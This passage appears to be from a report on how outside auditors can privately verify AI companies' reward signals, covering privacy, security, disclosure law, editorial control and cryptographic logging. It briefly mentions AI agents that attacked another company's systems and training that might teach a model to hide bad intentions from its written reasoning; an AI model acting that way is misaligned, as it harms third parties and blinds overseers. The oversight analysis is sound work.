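Here k is the largest number of pairs that any one person contributed, and ε controls the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one person changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 pairs, no annotator labeled more than 200 of them and ε is 0.5. The factor is then about 1.65, and the average noise is 200/0.5 = 400 pairs, or 0.4% of the dataset. That much noise would barely change a finding that flattering responses won 60% of the time.

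The same noise would make a finding about a small group useless. If annotators from one country labeled only 1,000 pairs, for example, the result could be off by 400. This matters because auditors are often looking for disagreements between groups. The auditor could study small groups on the premises and publish a description in words, but a detailed enough description could also identify someone.

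### Security

Every copy of a reward model or dataset gives attackers another target. METR (2026) reports that it had two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, METR saw attackers probing its systems, including a failed attempt to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it considers both incidents near misses and has increased its spending on security. An evaluator that stored several companies' reward models would be a much more attractive target.

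Some of the material may also be dangerous in itself. A grader that checks whether a model refuses to help with biological weapons could include examples of the answers it is supposed to catch.

Both points are good reasons for the auditor to work on the company's computers and take no copies. The risk is then similar to giving another employee access. The auditor could still learn enough from the scores to build a rough copy of the reward model, so the company could reasonably limit the number of queries. A few thousand well-chosen pairs are enough to test for a particular bias, fewer than the tens of thousands Christian and colleagues used to train their reward models.

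### Compelled speech in the United States

A US company can object to a disclosure law even when the information isn't secret, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. The Supreme Court allowed an exception in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements. Governments may require advertisers to include factual, uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't too burdensome.

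Courts have been less tolerant of laws that make companies take positions. In September 2024, a federal appeals court found that California probably couldn't make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A month earlier, the same court had ruled against a California requirement that online businesses assess how their products might harm children. Companies would have given those assessments to the state attorney general on request, not to the public, so keeping disclosures confidential isn't enough to resolve this objection.

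A better answer is to ask for existing records and plain facts. For example, an auditor can ask what weight the company gave to user approval, instead of asking for its opinion on whether the reward endangers users. The auditor can then form that opinion and publish it as its own. A company might still argue that its choice of rewards is an editorial judgment about what its model should say, and courts have not settled how far that argument applies.

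The Fourth Amendment also limits how officials can inspect records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police read hotels' guest registers on demand, because hotels couldn't have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. Trading firms wanted a similar protection when they insisted on subpoenas.

### Who controls the auditor's report

A company that lets auditors in may still want to decide what they publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the discussions, because they feared that findings could reveal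 trade secrets.

Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over evaluators' reports as of October 5, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8, according to Stan's (2026) summary, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't fit all its work with evaluators. It said those it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, while it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms as they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't seek to approve whole reports, but normally removes confidential details and lets evaluators say when it has made substantial cuts.

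These explanations are reasonable but incomplete. Another person told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with evidence about a model's risks. This overlap is probably worse for objectives than for most subjects, because a harmful reward signal can be both the information a company wants to protect and the problem an audit is meant to find.

Changes to wording are also harder for readers to detect than marked deletions, because readers can't see how strongly a softened sentence was originally worded. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes an August investigation by METR and Redwood Research into OpenAI agents that had attacked another company's systems. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had access to more than a thousand logs. After hearing OpenAI's comments, they changed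 the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stated that, apart from the exclusions they identified, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it would give a METR team employee-like access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

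### What evaluators have learned in confidence

METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report is a useful test of confidential access because it included questions about rewards. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not directly penalized the model for reasoning in its chain of thought about deception, reward hacking or other misconduct.

A confidential question about a reward changed the public account of one model's risks. Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. METR then gave less weight to the absence of bad intentions in the model's written reasoning, since training might have taught the model not to write them down.

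METR could ask about much more than it could verify. It had permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the answers. METR also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used in training. The nonpublic materials it lists include reports, sample test data and written answers, but no reward code or training logs. If Anthropic had repeated its first answer, METR would have had little chance of finding the error.

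The nondisclosure agreement let Anthropic review the text before publication, and Anthropic made no changes. METR also publicly assessed Anthropic's redactions, including whether the stated reasons were sound and whether the redacted material affected METR's disagreements with the report. METR applied the same criteria to Anthropic's later report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). These assessments give readers who trust METR some protection against self-serving redactions.

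Redactions have since become more of a problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on subjects such as training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say so and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

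Anthropic's power to redact didn't stop METR from disagreeing with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Still, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders couldn't check which was best. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. The auditor's reputation also matters more when the evidence is private. Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in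 AI risk. A private audit should therefore depend as little as possible on trust in the auditor.

### A private audit, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company's rewards favor flattery. The auditor and the company first agree in writing on the questions, the model version and the records the auditor may see. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) notes that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluators' access or reporting, so the contract has to settle both. It should list the kinds of detail the company may remove from the report, such as reward weights and code, set a deadline for removing them, and name a third party to resolve disputes. The company may correct factual errors but may not change the conclusions.

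Next, the company computes a *cryptographic hash* of its reward code, weights and data. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing even one character of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same hash. The company sends the hash to the auditor and keeps the file. If it later shows the auditor an altered file, the hash won't match.

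A plain hash can reveal a short secret. If a file contained only two weights between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, a rival could hash all 101 × 101 = 10,201 possibilities in less than a second and see which one matched. The company should therefore add a long random string before hashing:

c = H(s ‖ f)

Here H is the hash function, s is the random string, f is the file, and ‖ means concatenation. The company publishes c and keeps s until the auditor needs to check the file.

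The auditor then brings pairs of responses to the company's premises. Each pair has one candid response and one flattering response, matched as closely as possible in other respects. The company must not see the pairs until it has finalized its record, or it could adjust the code to pass. The auditor should give the company a hash of the full set of pairs beforehand, so that the auditor can't later drop pairs that spoil an interesting result. The company's computer scores every response on each signal and on the total. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on how often the flattering response wins is about three percentage points.

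The company hashes each preference record separately, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. This structure, called a *Merkle tree*, lets the company use 20 other hashes to prove that a record belongs to a fixed dataset of a million. After the company has fixed the dataset, the auditor chooses records at random, reads them, and has new annotators relabel some of them on the premises.

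Sampling can't reveal records that the company left out, so the auditor should compare the number of logged responses with the number implied by the training settings. At 128 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt, as in Nano's training, 1,000 steps produce 2,048,000 scored responses. A log with only 1.9 million is missing about 7% of them, and the company has to explain why.

Finally, the auditor publishes the findings without the code, data or weights. The auditor might report that the total reward was higher for the flattering response in 58% of pairs, up from 41% for the previous model, and that user approval accounted for most of the change. The report should also describe the test and disclose any redactions that affected the conclusions. Even numbers that seem harmless can reveal confidential details. If a reward is a weighted sum of five signals, a reader who has all five scores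 and the total for five suitable responses can solve for the weights.

### Whether the reward shown was the reward used

A hash proves that a file hasn't changed since the company made the hash, but not that the company trained its model with that file. A dishonest company could write clean reward code for the auditor and hash it the day before the visit. Requiring the company to register hashes throughout training makes this much harder, because it would have to plan the deception from the beginning.

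*Signed logs* extend this idea to the whole run. At every step, the training program records the hash of the reward code, the responses, their scores and the hash of the updated model. It then links the entry to the previous one:

hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁ ‖ eₜ)

Here eₜ is the entry for step t and hₜ is the hash of the log up to that point. Changing an old entry would change every later hash. The company signs each hash with a digital key and sends it to an outside party, which records the date. If Nano's responses averaged 5,000 tokens, at about four bytes per token, the logged text of 1,000 steps would take up about 41 gigabytes, which fits on a USB stick.

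An entry's signature and date show who made it and when, but the entry could still be false. Some recent AI chips can sign a statement of which software they loaded, which would make false entries harder to produce. The auditor would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer and check the software across perhaps thousands of chips.

The auditor can test the log by rescoring a random sample of its responses with the code the company disclosed. If the company used another formula for even 1% of responses and logged the resulting scores, a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include at least one mismatch. AI graders may score the same response slightly differently each time, so the auditor has to measure that variation first. A company could defeat this test by logging one set of scores and training on another.

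*Repeating training segments* addresses that problem. The auditor picks a saved copy of the model, and the company reruns the next few steps using the logged responses and scores. The result should match the next saved copy. If the company divided a run into 1,000 segments and used a hidden reward in 5% of them, rerunning 59 random segments would give a 95% chance of including at least one with the hidden reward. This would take at most 5.9% of the run's original computation, and probably less, because the model doesn't have to write the responses again.

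The match won't be perfect, because chips can add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently. The auditor has to allow for small differences, and a company could hide a small change to a weight among them. The saved copies also need a lot of storage. One copy of a 30-billion-parameter model, including the running averages needed to resume training, takes up roughly 400 gigabytes, so 1,000 copies would need about 400 terabytes.

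*Zero-knowledge proofs* could in principle provide stronger evidence with less disclosure. They let a company prove that it did a calculation correctly on a fixed set of inputs without revealing them. Such proofs are easy to produce for a weighted sum but slow for an entire neural network. A 2024 system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter language model. At that speed, proving all 2,048 scores in one step of Nano's training would take about three weeks on one machine, while proving a sample of 20 would take five hours.

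Proving the training itself is harder still. Kaizen, another system from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, one step for a 30-billion-parameter model would take about a month, without counting the much larger amount of text in each step. Newer systems may be far faster, but they would have to be thousands of times faster to prove a commercial training run.

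| Method | What it can establish | Approximate cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed logs | The company hasn't altered its records since a given date | Tens of gigabytes for 1,000 steps | The original entries may be false |
| Rescoring | The disclosed code produces the logged scores | Running the graders on a sample | Training may have used other scores |
| Repeated segments | The logged scores produce the recorded changes to the model | Up to 5.9% of the run, plus storage | Rounding can hide small changes |
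| Zero-knowledge proofs | A particular calculation used the fixed code and data | Minutes per score; perhaps a month per training step at 2024 speeds | Too slow for a whole run |

For now, an auditor would probably do best with signed logs of the whole run, a large rescored sample and a few dozen repeated segments. The auditor also needs to check that the last model in the log is the one customers use, for example by comparing its hash with the hash of the files on the company's servers.

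The chain of records must also cover earlier models whose habits the current one may have picked up, as with OpenAI's goblins. Many of these records probably don't exist for older models. Evaluators already inside a company during training, such as Apollo Research's team at OpenAI, could ask it to start the log before the next run.
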